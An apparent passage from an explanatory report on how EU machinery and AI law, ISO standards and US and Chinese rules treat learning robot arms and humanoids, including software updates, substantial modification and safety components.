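| The manufacturer sends out a policy update that it planned and assessed before sale | No |
| A factory retrains the arm to swing wider and moves the light curtain back | Probably not, if the safety control system stays the same |
| A factory teaches the arm to use a knife and has to add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller | Yes, if the manufacturer had not planned for it |
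| A technician replaces a worn brake with an identical one | No |

As the wider swing shows, a change can make the arm more dangerous without counting as substantial, because the definition also depends on which new protection the change requires. The factory still has duties to its workers under workplace safety law, and it should repeat the relevant tests whether or not the change is legally substantial.

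According to the preamble to the European Union's law, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, so calling an update planned does not exempt it from assessment. A vague plan to "improve performance" would give an assessor little to examine, but pre-approved limits on speed, load and position would show what the manufacturer had considered.

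If the arm learns to leave its permitted space, its user has probably not made a substantial modification. The control system was supposed to keep the arm within that space, so the arm may never have complied with the requirements. If the user disabled the limit first, responsibility could shift to the user, and the log of interventions would matter as evidence.

Official advice on these cases has been slow to arrive. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) listed substantial modification as still under discussion, with "slow progress" after two meetings.

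### What the 2026 amendment changed

The arm's detector could originally have come under two sets of detailed rules, because the EU's AI Act also regulates AI used for safety. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines.

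The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as training data, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

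For about 18 months after January 2027, the arm may have to meet only the requirements already in Annex III. These include the rules on learning and movement space, so a manufacturer cannot treat the period as an exemption.

According to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the new requirements will affect a machine only if its AI serves as a safety component and the machine or component belongs to a category in Annex I. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

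The amendment did not define "self-evolving" or change the categories in Annex I. Under the narrow reading of that term, a frozen detector built into the arm would be in none of those categories, so it could be exempt from both the compulsory third-party assessment and the new AI requirements.

### What technical standards add

ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard, requires integrators to measure contact forces. It also specifies how reliable a robot's safety functions must be and calls for cybersecurity measures where an intrusion could endanger people. Meeting the standard is useful evidence of the bench arm's safety, but it does not show how often a working camera fails to detect a person.

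In the EU, an ISO standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it, and only for the requirements it covers. In April 2026, the European Commission reported that a review of around 670 machinery standards was nearly complete. The Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard did not cover new requirements, including those on AI. An assessor should therefore check for restrictions as well as the standard's number.

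Standards can even conflict with the law, so a manufacturer that follows one could still break the law. At the same meeting, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, would permit alternatives where the regulation requires physical guards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI and functional safety, offering guidance rather than requirements. It classifies AI by its role. The bench arm's detector has the most demanding role because it makes the safety decision itself. A policy that only plans hand-overs has a less demanding role, although it can still increase how often the safety function has to act. Engineers following the report also assess whether existing safety standards can deal with the technology and, if not, whether they can find other ways to show that it is safe.

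ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this approach into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. It too will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO is drafting a standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, with a target date of May 2028, 16 months after the machinery regulation starts to apply. Until then, the law still requires a humanoid's manufacturer to show, without this standard, that a protective stop does not make the robot fall on someone. The fail-passive gap makes this difficult.

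### The United States and China

The United States does not generally require an outside body to approve an industrial robot before it is sold. Federal workplace law mainly places duties on employers, who must guard dangerous machines, control hazardous energy during maintenance and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces these duties, has no standard specifically for robots.

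The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, so an employer who ignores it takes a legal risk. If a factory in Michigan retrained the bench arm's detector, no federal rule would require a notified body or its equivalent to examine the change, but the factory would still be responsible if the detector no longer protected its workers.

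China's mandatory national standards have legal force, while its recommended ones are generally voluntary. Its December 2026 draft ethics standard for humanoids is intended to be mandatory, but manufacturers do not have to follow a draft, and the requirements may change before adoption. If China adopts it as a mandatory standard, humanoids there will have to meet requirements written specifically for them, whereas the EU regulates humanoids under the same machinery law as the bench arm.
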